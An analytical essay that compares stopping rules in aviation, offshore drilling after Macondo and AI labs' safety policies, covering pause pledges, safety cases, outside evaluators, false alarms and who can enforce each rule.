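A gate covers only the dangers its designers thought of. At Little Rock the main danger was a storm, and no limit on speed or descent rate would have shown the crew where it was. In an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Berman and Dismukes suggest a more flexible method, in which crews state the threat, how they would recognise it, and their plan for dealing with it. They then ask "What if our assumptions are wrong?" and work out how they would find out, and whether that would be soon enough.

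The Little Rock crew assumed that they would land before the storm arrived. The radar, the wind reports or the view outside could have shown them they were wrong. But their turn away from the airport would point the radar in the wrong direction for about seven minutes, so they might not have found out in time. A crew that had noticed this could have agreed to hold or divert if the controller reported another sudden change of wind. They would have had to think this through early, before their workload rose.

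Berman and Dismukes also want airlines to publish their limits as hard-and-fast rules, and to train and check crews on them. Blajev and Curtis would allow some discretion. For example, an airline might require a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, but let the crew extend this to ten seconds on a long, dry runway if they all agree before descending. The two positions are compatible as long as crews settle the exceptions in advance, because a captain who makes one up at 300 feet is relying on the judgment that the rule was meant to replace.

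### Pressure tests after Macondo

At Macondo, nobody had written down what a failed test would look like. Since October 2010, US regulators have required a negative pressure test on wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed. Under the 2016 version of the rule, a company must submit its test procedure and success criteria with its application to drill and get approval for any change. If the crew sees a sign of failure, such as rising pressure or flow, it must investigate immediately. If the investigation confirms a failure, the company must correct the problem, contact the regulator and get approval before testing again.

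The rise in pressure to 773 psi at 5:26 pm would have triggered this rule. The rule might not have stopped the crew, because they did look for the cause of the later 1,400 psi and attributed it to the bladder effect. People on the rig must still recognise that their investigation has confirmed a failure, though written criteria make a failure harder to explain away.

In 2019 the regulator loosened some of the wider well-control rules, including some on testing blowout preventers and monitoring wells from shore, and in 2023 it tightened some of the blowout preventer rules again. The negative pressure test remained compulsory throughout. A government can weaken a rule under pressure from industry, but it normally has to publish a proposal and take comments first, so a drilling crew can't get the rule changed in an evening.

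### The rules AI labs wrote for themselves

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its ability to build them got ahead of its ability to make them safe. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic reasoned that it would achieve little by stopping on its own while less careful developers carried on. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

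Anthropic's argument has some merit, but a lab has the most to lose by stopping when the race is close, and that is when a stopping rule is supposed to hold. A pledge that lapses when a rival catches up does little to protect against competitive pressure.

After removing the pledge, Anthropic held back risky training exercises that summer and later delayed its next large training run, so the change doesn't show that the company had become unwilling to stop. A company can stop without a rule, but outsiders then have no way to predict when it will.

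OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a similar exception. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make it harder to abandon a requirement quietly. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them, probably while losing customers to a rival's new model.

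In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A run that needs a safety case can't start until somebody has made a convincing argument for it, so missing evidence becomes a reason to wait. The people writing the argument will usually want the run to go ahead, so someone else has to read it and be able to reject it.

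Outside evaluators might do that. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators wouldn't have chosen the launch date, and they could see the evidence while there was still time to act on it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without Apollo Research's results on the final version. Evaluators inside a lab could provide such results if they can test the final version and publish their findings without the lab's permission.

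### False alarms, and rules that people rewrite

A lab with many stopping rules will often stop when nothing is wrong. Suppose it runs 20 independent tests, and a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each one. The chance that a sound model fails at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If any failure blocks the launch, staff will soon learn to override the rule, much as pilots have learned to ignore gates.

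A lab can deal with this by repeating a failed test and cancelling only if the model fails again. If the two runs are independent, a sound model fails both 0.25% of the time, and the chance of this happening on at least one of the 20 tests falls to about 5%. However, more faulty models will pass, because a model with a fault that makes it fail a given test 80% of the time will fail it twice only 64% of the time. If a broken test environment caused the first failure, it will probably cause the second as well, so staff should repeat the test in a different environment.

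The risk that people will rewrite a rule is harder to deal with, because some rules are wrong and a company that could never change them would be stuck with its early mistakes. A sensible compromise is to let people change a rule at any time but apply the change only to later projects. A lab could then relax a limit for its next model, but not for the one that had just failed the test. This policy would probably need an exception for faulty tests, and someone outside the project should decide when it applies.

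### Who can enforce the rule

| | Who sets the limits | Who can see a breach | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline approach | The airline | The crew, and managers through flight data | Either pilot at the time; the airline afterwards |
| Offshore pressure test | The company, with the regulator's approval | The crew, and the regulator through required records | Anyone on the rig at the time; the regulator, which must approve a retest |
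| AI training or release | The lab | Its staff, and any evaluators it admits | The lab's leaders; a state attorney general in some cases |

The entry for state attorneys general refers mainly to California, where a law passed in 2025 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. The developer can still change the framework fairly easily, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

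Airlines have onboard recorders, managers with authority over the pilots and a written limit, yet crews still break the rule nearly every time it applies. The people who receive the information mostly don't act on it. The offshore rule is stronger in one way, because after a confirmed failure the crew needs permission from someone with no stake in finishing the well. No AI lab has given an outsider that power over a launch. The closest equivalent would be an evaluator who could delay a release, even by a week, until a test is repeated.
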